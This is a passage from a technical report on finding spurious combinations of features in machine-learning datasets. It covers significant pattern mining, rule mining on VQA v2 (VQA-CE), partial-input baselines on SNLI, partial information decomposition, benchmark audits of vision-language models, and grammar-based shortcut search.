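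We can decide what to test after seeing the data and still keep the guarantee against false alarms, because Ψ depends only on how often the combination occurs and how many examples have each label, not on which labels occur with the combination.

The remaining step is to find all combinations that occur at least σ times without checking all 10³⁰¹ candidates. Data miners call this frequent itemset mining, a name that comes from shops that wanted to know which products people buy together. Adding a feature to a combination can never make it more common. If "not" and "good" appear together in only 12 reviews, no combination that includes both can occur 20 times, so the search can skip all of them.

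LAMP (the Limitless-Arity Multiple-testing Procedure), built to find gene-regulating motifs, combines this kind of search with Tarone's idea. It starts with a high σ and lowers it one step at a time until too many combinations qualify. Llinares and colleagues start with a low σ instead, and abandon each step as soon as the count gets too large. This was at least about ten times faster in 17 of their 18 test cases.

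Llinares and colleagues found that σ was 41 for RCV1, a collection of 20,242 news stories with 44,504 features. A high σ is a bad sign because Ψ shrinks so quickly that only an enormous number of frequent combinations can raise σ that far. With equally common labels, a σ of 41 would allow up to 0.05 × 2⁴¹, or about 110 billion, tests. They expect the search for significant combinations to mostly fail when σ is large.

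The method discards combinations for being rare, never for being uncorrelated with the label, so it can detect parities, unlike the greedy methods described earlier. In the four short reviews, "not" and "good" together always go with an unfavourable label, and with enough such reviews the test would find this. But the method uses only examples where all the features in a combination are present. Finding that "not" without "good" goes with a favourable label would require adding "lacks *good*" as a feature. Doing this for every feature doubles the number of features and makes many more combinations frequent.

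LAMP also treats overlapping combinations as if they were separate tests. "Not" with "very good" and "not" with "good" may appear in nearly the same reviews, so if one is associated with the label by chance, the other probably is too. As *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (2024) explains, this makes LAMP miss real associations that Westfall–Young permutation testing can find. That method shuffles the labels many times, records the smallest p-value among all combinations in each shuffle, and sets the threshold so that only 5% of shuffles would produce a false alarm. But it has to search each shuffled dataset for combinations, and *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) gives the usual number of shuffles as about 10,000.

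According to the same 2015 paper, the overwhelming majority of work on finding significant patterns didn't correct for multiple testing. The best-known search for predictive combinations in a machine learning dataset doesn't either.

### Mining rules from questions about photographs

In visual question answering, a model is given a photograph and a question about it. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how VQA v2, a widely used dataset for this task, was built to balance the answers in an earlier version. In that version, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began with "What sport is". For almost every question, VQA v2 adds a second, similar photograph with a different answer. This weakens the link between questions and answers. But photographs of different sports usually show different equipment, so a few words in the question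 and an object in the photograph may still predict the answer together.

To find such combinations, *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) represents each training example as a list of yes-or-no features: about 13,000 for words in the question, 1,600 for objects that an automatic detector found in the photograph, and 3,000 for answers. One example might contain the words "what", "color" and "plant", the object *leaf* and the answer "green".

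They ran a frequent itemset miner on these lists and kept the sets that included an answer. Each set becomes a rule that predicts the answer from the other items. For example, {what, color, plant, green} becomes "if the question contains *what*, *color* and *plant*, answer *green*". A rule's support is the number of examples that contain the combination, and its confidence is the share of those examples for which the rule's answer is correct. Confidence is the same quantity as p̂ in the z-test.

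Three filters then thin out the rules:

- A rule has to have a confidence of at least 30% on the training data.
- If several rules have the same combination but different answers, only the one with the highest confidence stays. When "is" and "there" go with "yes" 70% of the time and with "no" 30% of the time, the "no" rule goes.
- A rule goes if a shorter rule, made from some of the same features, gives the same answer with higher confidence. If adding "cat" to "is" and "there" lowers the confidence of "yes" to 60%, the rule with "cat" adds nothing.

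About 1.12 million rules were left. Roughly 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the other million (some 90%) use both. For example, one rule predicts the answer "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the 667 training examples with that combination, and for 288 of 291 in the validation set, which Dancette and colleagues hadn't used to mine the rules. In one of the exceptions, the photograph contains a racket, but the question is "What sport field is in the background?" and the answer is "soccer".

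The 1.12 million rules outnumber the roughly 413,000 examples because many rules overlap. For example, "what", "animals" and a giraffe form one rule, and adding "these" makes another. The rule count therefore overstates the number of separate biases in VQA v2. Mixed rules, which combine words and objects, are common partly because there are many more ways to choose a few features from both lists than from one. A better sign of their importance is that when several rules apply to an example, the one with the highest confidence is mixed 92% of the time.

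Some of the rules must be due to chance, because the minimum support was only about eight examples. Suppose a tenth of all questions have a certain answer, and an unrelated combination occurs in eight questions. There is about a 3.8% chance that at least three of the eight have that answer, which is enough for a confidence above 30%. About 38,000 out of a million such combinations would therefore pass. The third filter doesn't help much, because it keeps a longer rule that beats the shorter one by any margin, even one due to chance.

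Dancette and colleagues checked their rules on the validation set, where at least as many rules had a confidence above 90% as on the training set. But a rule that applies to only one or two validation examples will often be right for all of them, so the rules above 90% may be quite different on the two sets. The rules' accuracy at answering questions is stronger evidence that they capture something real. Dancette and colleagues kept the most confident correct rule for each training example, which left 115,718 rules, and answered each validation question by a vote among these rules. This gave the right answer for 42.3% of the questions, compared with 44.1% for a neural network given only the questions, one of the partial-input baselines that the next section discusses.

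### Questions on which every rule fails

A model that relied on the rules would do badly where they fail. Dancette and colleagues therefore divided the 214,354 validation examples into three groups. At least one matching rule gives the right answer for 147,681 "easy" examples. Another 63,298 are counterexamples, for which one or more rules apply and all are wrong. No rule applies to the remaining 3,375, which they set aside. The resulting test, VQA-CE, works on any model trained on VQA v2, without retraining.

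They tested several models current in 2021. UpDown, which represents a photograph as a set of detected objects, got 63.5% right overall but only 33.9% on the counterexamples. ViLBERT, which was pretrained on a large collection of captioned photographs, got 67.8% overall and 39.2% on the counterexamples. The network that saw only questions got 44.1% overall and 11.6% on the counterexamples.

Relying on rules explains only part of this drop of about 30 points. Most yes-or-no questions, which can be guessed correctly half the time, are in the easy group, while the counterexamples are mostly questions beginning with "what", "where" or "why", which have thousands of possible answers. Even a model that never used a spurious combination would probably do worse on the counterexamples. Dancette and colleagues also looked through the counterexamples and found a minority with wrong or ambiguous answers,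 and a case where the detector mistook a scooter for a skateboard.

Comparing versions of the same model avoids most of these problems, because the examples stay the same. Dancette and colleagues trained UpDown with seven methods meant to reduce bias. Most had done well on VQA-CP v2, an older test that rearranges the data so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with plain UpDown.

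| Method | VQA-CP v2 | Counterexamples | All validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandImg | +15.63 | +0.50 | −0.18 |
| LMH+CSS | +19.21 | +0.45 | −9.97 |
| LfF | −0.25 | +0.36 | +0.05 |
| LMH | +12.31 | +0.35 | −2.37 |
| ESR | +8.76 | −0.65 | −0.56 |
| LMH+RMFE | +14.81 | −0.77 | −2.56 |
| RUBi | +4.49 | −1.66 | −1.64 |

No method gained more than half a point on the counterexamples, and three lost points. On the first version of the dataset, LMH gained 1.1 points on the counterexamples but lost 3.1 overall. Dancette and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs, so gains this small could be due to chance.

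They suggest that most of the methods succeed on VQA-CP v2 by exploiting how it was built. If the common answers in training are nearly always rare in testing, a model can score well by avoiding them. VQA-CE doesn't reverse the answers like this, and it covers combinations of words and objects that these methods weren't designed for. Either difference could explain the disappointing results, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

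Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, came closer to separating them. They built nine test sets from VQA v2, each aimed at a different feature or combination. For each example, they identified the question type ("what color"), the keyword and object most strongly associated with the answer, and the top pairs of keywords and objects. To build the test set for keyword and object together, for example, they grouped the examples that shared both, kept the groups in which some answers were much more common than others, and selected the examples with the rare answers.

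LMH, which corrects for question type, raised UpDown's accuracy by 0.9 points on the question-type test set, but lowered it by 3.2 points on the test set for keyword and object together and by 8.3 points on ordinary test data. Si and colleagues also tried versions of LMH that correct for the whole question or for the image, and neither helped on all nine test sets. These results support the view that correcting for one kind of feature does little about the others.

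More surprisingly, the test sets for higher-order combinations were easier than the one for question type alone. UpDown's accuracy was 65.2% on ordinary test data, 32.4% on answers that were rare for the question type, 54.3% on answers that were rare for the keyword and object, and 56.9% on answers that were rare for all three features combined. Groups based on larger combinations can be very small. Grouping the 461,124 training examples by all three features produces 183,683 groups of about 2.5 examples each, so a model can learn little from any one group. Si and colleagues found that accuracy on rare answers was generally higher where the training groups were more balanced, which could explain the pattern even if models rely on larger combinations as much as on smaller ones.

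### Do models use the rules?

A model may not use a rule that holds in the data. For example, a model that recognises tennis from the court, the net and the players' clothes will also answer "tennis" whenever the rule about rackets predicts it. Mining the training data can therefore find combinations that a model could use, but it can't show which ones the model actually uses.

One way to get closer is to mine the model's answers instead of the correct ones. Manjunatha, Saini and Davis (2018) did this in *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models*, using a network slightly behind the best of its time. The network's attention map shows how much weight it gives to each part of a photograph. For each validation question, they drew the smallest box that held 30% of the attention and matched its contents to one of 1,250 "visual words", which are clusters of similar image patches.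 They then mined rules that predict the network's answer from the visual word and words in the question.

When asked about the time of day, the network tended to answer "afternoon" if it attended to a bright sky and "night" if it attended to a dark one, which is sensible. Other answers suggest that it hardly used the photograph. It often gave "movement" as the reason for a blurry picture and "safety" as the reason for a helmet, and the rules for these answers contained no visual words. Manjunatha and colleagues expect that the network would also answer "movement" for an irrelevant photograph. This would be easy to test, but they don't report doing so.

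They also noticed that for questions about what a man is doing, the rules led to answers such as surfing, skateboarding, snowboarding and playing Wii, while for a woman the rules they list lead only to "texting". The support they report for the texting rule amounts to about four questions out of more than 200,000. As they suggest, the lack of varied rules for women may well reflect how the photographs were chosen, but four questions are very little evidence of what the network does with pictures of women.

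Dancette and colleagues instead looked for mined rules that agreed with a model's answers. Their best examples are rules that UpDown and ViLBERT followed every time. When a question contained "what", "this" and "sport" and the photograph showed a skateboard, both models answered "skateboarding" in all 31 validation examples, including four where this was wrong. The network that saw only questions never gave that answer and mostly answered "baseball". Another rule combined "doing" in the question with a man, a surfboard and a hand in the photograph. Both models answered "surfing" in all 55 examples, including seven that had a different correct answer.

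Only a rule's counterexamples help show whether a model uses it, since any good model will agree with the rule when the rule is right. The four and seven shared mistakes suggest that the model uses these rules. But Dancette and colleagues picked them from a very large number of rules because they matched the model's answers so well, and several others in their list apply to just five or six validation examples, of which the rule gets one or two wrong. With that many rules to choose from, some would match a model's few mistakes by chance.

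Even a perfect match on many mistakes would leave open which features matter to the model. It might respond to the skateboard alone, whatever the question says, or to a ramp that is usually in the same pictures. To find out, one would have to change the photograph or the question, for example by removing the skateboard and leaving everything else as it was, and see whether the answer changes. The rules are also blind to word order and to where objects are in the picture, so a model may use patterns that no such rule can express. (Grammar-based searches, described later, can express some of these.)

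### Newer models

The gap on VQA-CE has since shrunk. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, trained PaliGemma-3B, a Google vision-language model, on VQA v2. The model got 86.3% right on the validation set and 71.7% on the counterexamples, a gap of about 15 points, half of UpDown's.

Before this training, PaliGemma scored only 54.4% and 30.7%. Training on VQA v2 more than doubled its accuracy on the examples where the dataset's predictive combinations mislead. A capable model can evidently still learn a good deal about the task from a dataset full of such combinations. It is less clear how much PaliGemma relies on the combinations that remain, because Huang and colleagues don't report whether its wrong answers match those the rules predict.

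Special training methods again made little difference or lowered accuracy. Training only the last layer first and then the whole model raised accuracy on the counterexamples by one point, to 72.7%, and lowered it by 0.3 points on the validation set. Averaging the trained model's weights with its original weights lowered accuracy on the counterexamples to 48.7%, although this method had made image classifiers more robust in earlier work.

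There don't seem to be VQA-CE results for the strongest models of 2026, but some recent open models still use simpler shortcuts. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash on 13 spatial tasks with all the images removed. Many of the scores that held up came from models repeating a single answer that happened to be common. Removing the images shows what a model can do with just the question and the answer format, but it also removes the objects, so this kind of test can't detect a reliance on words and objects together.

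## Using models and information measures to expose combinations

Removing the images from a visual benchmark is one example of a partial-input baseline, which tests whether part of each input is enough to give the label away. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose a part of the input, such as one of the two sentences in SNLI.
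2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

SNLI's annotators read a premise sentence and wrote a hypothesis sentence to fit each label. Whether a hypothesis follows depends on its premise, so a model that sees only hypotheses should be correct about a third of the time. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model, on hypotheses alone, and it was correct 70.1% of the time.

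A score like that shows that a model can solve much of the dataset without doing the task. A low score means only that one model found no usable pattern in the part of the input it saw, but researchers have treated low scores as evidence that a dataset is difficult or well made.

### A label split between two sentences

To demonstrate this, Feng and colleagues built versions of SNLI in which a trivial pattern in the full input predicts the label perfectly. In the first, every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance because identical inputs have conflicting labels. A premise-only model would get everything right, though, so checking both halves would reveal the pattern.

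The second version gets past both checks. Each premise contains one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis contains one of B, D and F. Together they determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

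Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word leaves all three labels equally likely, but two together determine the label. This is a three-label version of parity. If we number the rows and columns 0, 1 and 2, the label depends only on the column number minus the row number, with −1 counted as 2 and −2 as 1.

When the code words appear in real SNLI sentences, a hypothesis-only model can still learn from the other words. To remove those words, Feng and colleagues use only the nine combinations as both the training set and the test set. No model given only the premise or only the hypothesis can then beat chance, but a model given both can score 100%.

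### One noun from the premise

Real datasets have no code words, so Feng and colleagues looked for something similar in SNLI itself. They gave the hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 70.1% |
| Hypothesis and last noun of the premise | 74.6% |
| Hypothesis and whole premise | 88.3% |

Examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong are often called "hard", on the assumption that solving them takes real inference. Feng and colleagues report that a second model, given the extra noun, solved 15% of them. This equals the 4.5-point gain divided by the 29.9% of examples that the first model got wrong, so it is probably a net figure, and the second model may have failed on some examples that the first got right.

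Annotators wrote hypotheses for all three labels from each premise, so the premise alone, including the noun, barely predicts the label. The gain must come from the noun and the hypothesis together, an example of a higher-order combination in a real dataset.

Whether the combination is spurious is less clear. In one test example, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying. The hypothesis-only model predicted "entailment", while the model with the noun correctly predicted "contradiction". The nearest training examples in the second model's internal representation also paired a camera with crying, and all were contradictions, presumably because people smile for photographs. The word "camera" doesn't imply that a boy isn't crying, so this looks like a shortcut.

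In another example, though, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A train can be a toy, so the noun is weak but legitimate evidence. Feng and colleagues treat the added noun as useless to humans, which seems too strong. Some of the 15% is probably ordinary inference from very little information. But they tried only one word per premise, and other words may also form shortcuts. The remaining 14-point gap between the second model and the full one could come from any mixture of inference and shortcuts.

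### Models that could ignore the premise

High scores are also easy to misread. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) examines whether a model trained on full SNLI examples relies on the hypothesis alone just because it can.

They began with test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, since these were most likely to contain cues that gave away the label. They then rewrote only the premise so that the label changed, which meant a model that ignored the premise would still predict the old label. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. This contradicts the original premise, where she is in a lush green field, but follows from the new one, where she is on an ox in the middle of the Sahara.

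RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, usually predicted the new label for the edited examples. There were 50 of these for each of the six possible label changes, and accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the changes but only 42% for neutral to entailment. The average was 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. The hypothesis may still have led the model to some wrong answers, or the edited examples may be harder. On 300 examples from a related task, where a model decides whether new information strengthens or weakens a hypothesis, accuracy was about 75%.

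Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model *might* ignore the rest of the input, but not proof that it does. That seems right, but a model can use the premise without reasoning from it. A model that had learned to answer "contradiction" when the premise contains "camera" and the hypothesis contains "crying" would also change its answer when someone edited the camera out.

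One check for simple shortcuts in the edited examples used a model that counts words and short phrases from both sentences. It scored 16% on SNLI, well below chance, partly because the selection favoured examples it had originally classified correctly. Such a model adds up the evidence from each phrase, so it can't learn that a word in the premise matters only when a certain word appears in the hypothesis. Its low score rules out shortcuts built from single phrases, but doesn't test for those that depend on pairs of words across the two sentences.

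### Comparing a restricted model with a freer one

Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every way a model might cheat. A more general test doesn't require choosing a part of the input. It compares a model that can only add up the effects of single features with one that can also use combinations. For yes-or-no features x₁ to x_d and a label that is + with probability p, the restricted model is

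log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d

In the restricted model, each feature shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, regardless of the other features. The freer model adds a term bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ for every pair, a term for every triple, and so on up to order k. With many features there are too many terms to write out, but boosted decision trees can model combinations without a separate term for each. A sum of trees with one split each is a restricted model, while a sum of trees up to k splits deep can use combinations of up to k features.

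Fitting both kinds of model to the conjunction and parity tables from the beginning of the report shows what to expect. The numbers are the average uncertainty left about the label, in bits, supposing there is enough data to fit the models exactly:

| | No features | Single features only | Pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Allowing pairs accounts for all of the improvement on the parity, while on the conjunction single features account for more than half of it and pairs add 0.14 bits.

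Accuracy would be a poor substitute for this measure, because comparing the two models' accuracies can miss the conjunction completely. On the conjunction table, the freer model is right 75% of the time. The restricted model assigns even odds to examples with exactly one feature, and if it breaks these ties in favour of −, it is also right 75% of the time.

The comparison has to use held-out examples, because the freer model has far more terms and will fit the training data better even if the labels are random. If it also predicts held-out examples better, and both models were adequately trained and tuned, some combination carries extra information about the label in this dataset. The gap doesn't identify the combination or show that it is spurious. Held-out examples from the same source share the same biases, and some combinations are legitimate, such as "not" and "good" in the four short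 reviews, where the combination is what the model is supposed to learn.

The absence of a gap is even weaker evidence. A combination may still exist but have an order above k or involve a feature nobody listed. There may be too few examples to learn it from. The training method may also fail to find it. Greedy trees, for example, often miss parities even when allowed to grow deep enough to represent them.

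Whether two features have a combined effect also depends on the scale. Suppose 50% of examples with neither feature are positive, and 80% of those with exactly one. If effects add up on the log-odds scale, 94% of examples with both should be positive. A model that adds up probabilities would predict 110%, which is impossible, so it would need a pair term whatever the actual rate was. A gap between models is therefore evidence of a combined effect only relative to the rule used to combine single features.

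### Measuring synergy

Information theory describes the data directly, without choosing such a rule. The mutual information between a label Y and a feature A is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(Y | A) is what remains, on average, once A is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when A and Y are independent. For two features, I(Y; A, B) measures what they reveal together, and interaction information compares this with what each reveals alone:

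I(Y; A, B) − I(Y; A) − I(Y; B)

(Some writers reverse the sign.) For a parity of two evenly split features, the value is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. For two copies of the label, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit, because the second copy adds no information.

A single number can't represent both effects. For example, texts might have four equally common labels, each combining a topic (film or book) with a sentiment (+ or −). The first half of each text reveals the topic and whether "not" is present. The second half reveals the topic and whether the adjective is "good" or "bad". The topic, the presence of "not" and the adjective vary independently, and the last two determine the sentiment as in the four reviews. Each half provides one bit, the topic, and both together provide two bits, the topic and the sentiment. The interaction information is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, even though determining the sentiment requires both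 halves.

Partial information decomposition avoids this cancellation by splitting the total into four parts, none of them negative:

I(Y; A, B) = Uni(A) + Uni(B) + Red + Syn

Uni(A) is the information unique to A, Red is what A and B both provide, and Syn, the synergy, is what only the two together provide. Each feature's own information is its unique part plus the redundant part:

I(Y; A) = Uni(A) + Red

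I(Y; B) = Uni(B) + Red

It follows that interaction information equals Syn − Red, which explains how it can be zero when both are large.

These three equations have four unknowns, so one part needs a separate definition. A popular definition uses every joint distribution Q of Y, A and B that has the same joint distributions of (Y, A) and of (Y, B) as the data. Uni(A) is the smallest amount of information, across all such Q, that A adds about Y when B is already known.

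For the parity, A alone is independent of the label, and so is B. A distribution in which A, B and Y are three independent coin flips keeps both relationships intact. Under it A adds nothing to B, so Uni(A) is 0, and so is Uni(B). Then Red = I(Y; A) − Uni(A) = 0, and the whole bit is synergy. The same calculation for the other examples gives:

| | I(Y; A) | I(Y; B) | I(Y; A, B) | Interaction | Unique (A, B) | Redundant | Synergistic |
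|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conjunction | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0, 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Topic and sentiment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The conjunction has 0.23 bits of synergy, but allowing pairs improved the model by only 0.14 bits. The two measures differ, and synergy can be present even when allowing pairs doesn't improve the model at all. If two clues each agree with the label 80% of the time and their errors are independent, adding their log-odds is the best way to combine them, so a pair term doesn't help. The decomposition still assigns 0.18 bits to synergy, because two clues that agree are stronger evidence than either one alone. High synergy is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't by itself establish that a dataset contains anything like a parity or a conjunction.

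*Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* applies these ideas to individual features. It gives each feature three numbers instead of one importance score: its mutual information with the label, its contribution to synergy, and the amount of redundancy. A feature that matters only through a parity would have zero mutual information with the label but a high contribution to synergy.

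### Unique information as a measure of spuriousness

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, use the decomposition to assess a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. They first developed the approach in 2024, dividing each image into a foreground F, which should determine the label, and a background B, which shouldn't. They measured spuriousness as the unique information in the background, which is information about the label that the foreground doesn't contain. When this is high, a model can predict the dataset's labels better by using the background.

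Images have far too many possible values to count, so they trained a network to compress foregrounds and backgrounds and sort each into clusters. They then counted how often each pair of clusters occurred with each label. One dataset, Waterbirds, places water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land, mostly matching. The two Dominoes datasets show a handwritten digit above a car or truck, and the digit acts as the background. Halder and colleagues compared each dataset with a balanced version in which all four combinations of background and label were equally common:

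| Dataset | Unique to background, before and after | Synergy, before and after | Worst-group accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.167 → 0.0001 | 0.018 → 0.023 | 30% → 87% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | 0.173 → 0.0002 | 0.007 → 0.015 | 91% → 91% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | 0.562 → 0.246 | 0.006 → 0.023 | 80% → 87% |

The Waterbirds results match the theory. On Dominoes 1.0, removing nearly all the unique information hardly changed accuracy, so a model doesn't always use the information in the background. The figure of 0.246 for balanced Dominoes 2.0 is odd, because a digit that is independent of the vehicle should provide no information about it. The 0.246 must come from something else in the digit images or from estimation error. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the data can greatly affect the values.

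Whether this measure misses a purely synergistic shortcut depends on where the features are. If the label follows the parity of two background features, such as waves and clouds, the background as a whole still predicts the label, and the measure can detect this as long as the clusters preserve both features. But if the label follows the parity of a background feature and an irrelevant foreground feature, such as whether there is water and whether the bird faces left, the background alone has no information about the label. Halder and colleagues prove that unique information can never exceed what the background provides alone, and they list this property as desirable. The measure is therefore exactly zero in this case, even though the shortcut predicts every label.

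The synergy term would capture such a shortcut, but it would also capture a legitimate dependence on foreground and background together, so simply adding it to the measure would create false alarms. In the table, synergy rose on all three datasets after balancing, but the increases are small enough that they could be estimation error. In 2025, Halder and colleagues tested several candidate measures on examples and counterexamples before proposing a new one. Their framework now distinguishes datasets where the best classifier needs both features jointly.

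### Why estimates come out too high

All these quantities assume known probabilities. Estimating the quantities from observed frequencies makes random data look informative. If a cell contains only two examples and their labels are random, the labels agree half the time, and the cell then seems to predict the label perfectly.

For N examples, the plug-in estimate of mutual information is too high by about

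(cells − 1)(labels − 1) / 2N

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With two labels and 10,000 examples, two yes-or-no features produce four cells and a negligible bias of 0.00015 nats. Ten features produce 1,024 cells and a bias of 1,023 / 20,000, or about 0.05 nats (0.07 bits), which is nearly as much information as feature A actually provides in the conjunction table. With 15 features, the formula gives 1.6 nats, more than twice the uncertainty in the label, and no longer applies. Nearly every label then looks predictable because most examples have a cell to themselves.

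The same bias affects comparisons between orders. I(Y; A, B) involves more cells than I(Y; A) and I(Y; B), so its bias is larger than both of theirs combined. Interaction information therefore comes out too high as well, and noise tends to look like synergy. With two yes-or-no features the excess is only 1/2N, but if A and B are clusters with ten values each, as they might be for images, it is 81 times larger.

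Shuffling the labels and repeating the estimate shows how large the estimate tends to be by chance. For ten evenly split features and 10,000 examples, the shuffled estimates would cluster around 0.05 nats, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. An estimate of 0.08 from the real labels would be far above chance, but 0.05 would be no evidence that the features predict the label. Someone who searches many groups of ten features for the highest estimate also has to correct for the search, as they would when running many significance tests.

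Unlike plug-in estimates, estimates from held-out data tend to be too low, because a model that has learned noise predicts new examples worse. If the two estimates agree, that is a good sign that there is enough data. If the plug-in estimate is high but no model predicts held-out labels better than guessing, the most likely explanation is that the estimate is mainly bias.

### Auditing benchmarks without the image

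Restricting inputs has recently become a common way to check benchmarks for vision-language models. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions.

A model can succeed without the image because it knows the subject, or because the benchmark has exploitable patterns. To separate the two, *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark's questions into five parts. It trains a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four parts with their answers, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this with each part held out in turn. Any improvement over the same model before training comes from patterns in the benchmark.

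| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (spatial questions about images) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The scores are the average probability given to the right option, or a measure of closeness for numerical answers. Training didn't improve the MMMU score, although it raised the share of questions answered correctly by 5.4 points. GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, answered 52.3% of MMMU questions correctly without the image, so most of the text-only success on MMMU probably comes from knowledge. VSI-Bench has simpler patterns, and more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". Questions about the same room might have inflated the VSI-Bench score, but keeping them in the same part of the data reduced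 the gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

Without this training, VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar looked similarly safe, with scores of 25.5 and 24.2. Training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by 5.4. A baseline that only prompts an existing model can therefore miss patterns that a model could learn. Brown and colleagues note that a small gain is only a lower bound, since a stronger model might learn more.

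Chance matters here as well. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on MMStar with and without images. The models' average accuracy was the same either way on 20.2% of the questions. When the researchers shuffled the no-image results across questions, 17.0% still matched. Only the remaining 3.2 points need an explanation, and knowledge is a plausible one, since the excess was largest in mathematics and science. Of the 303 questions with equal average accuracy, all three models got 164 wrong both times and only 26 right without the image.

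*Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 23 benchmarks with the normal question and image, the right question with a random image, the right image with a random question, or a random version of both. It used random inputs rather than blank ones because a blank image is unlike anything a model normally sees. Benchmarks designed to prevent guessing from the text often allowed guessing from the image. On MMBench, the right image with a random question scored 41 points above the random baseline. The answer options apparently stayed the same when the question changed, so a model could choose the one that matched the image.

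Averages could hide how well the question alone predicted the label. On COCO as a whole, predictions from the question alone were only slightly better than chance, but they were much better on questions about relative location.

Only four benchmarks, MME, POPE, COCO and V\*, seemed to depend mainly on question and image together. MME and POPE include questions with opposite answers about the same images, so neither the question nor the image predicts the answer alone. Madaan and colleagues recommend this design because it forces a model to use both inputs. But the code-word dataset also requires both inputs. POPE's questions are about whether objects are present, and a model could combine question and image without looking for the object, for example by answering "yes" to every question about forks when it sees a plate. Most of the rules that Dancette and colleagues mined from VQA v2 are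 combinations of this kind, which partial-input tests can't find.

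## Searching for structured patterns with grammars and language models

The rules that Dancette and colleagues mined record which words and objects are present, but not how they relate. Suppose an SNLI premise is "A man is walking". The hypothesis "A woman is walking" replaces the subject with its opposite, and annotators usually labeled such pairs "contradiction". The hypothesis "A man is waving at a woman" also contains the word "woman", but it adds her as a second person, so the label is probably "neutral". A flat list of word pairs can't distinguish these cases, because both have "man" in the premise and "woman" in the hypothesis.

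Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, used a grammar to align words that play the same role in the two sentences, then compared the aligned pairs with simpler features made from the same words. Each entry below gives the number of training examples with the feature and the share of them that are contradictions.

| Pattern | Aligned words | Same words anywhere in the two sentences | Hypothesis word alone |
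|---|---|---|---|
| Subject antonym (man/woman) | 1,235 (91%) | 3,299 (66%) | 28,372 (36%) |
| Verb antonym (standing/sitting) | 695 (93%) | 1,322 (84%) | 13,292 (46%) |
| Adjective antonym (black/white) | 560 (77%) | 2,664 (59%) | 4,920 (46%) |

Each label applies to a third of the examples, so the hypothesis words in the first row predict the label barely better than chance. The premise alone barely predicts it either. Subject antonyms are therefore a combination that someone checking single words would almost certainly miss.

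The pattern is also close to a parity. When each subject is either a man or a woman, a contradiction is likely if the two differ, in either order. It isn't a full parity because matching subjects don't determine the label.

Alignment doesn't always help this much. In QQP, pairs of questions that share a popular topic, such as a third world war, are paraphrases 83% of the time with alignment and 82% without.

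### Inducing a grammar

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that expand symbols into other symbols or words until only words remain. In a probabilistic grammar each rule has a probability, and the probability of a parse tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. The probability of a sentence x is the sum over all trees t that produce it:

p(x) = Σₜ p(t)

Friedman and colleagues don't tell the grammar what a noun or a verb is. They start with 96 unnamed symbols, 64 of which produce words, and let a neural network adjust the rule probabilities to make the training texts as likely as possible. The search for patterns then has five steps:

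1. Induce one grammar from all the training texts, without using their labels.
2. Find the most likely tree for each text.
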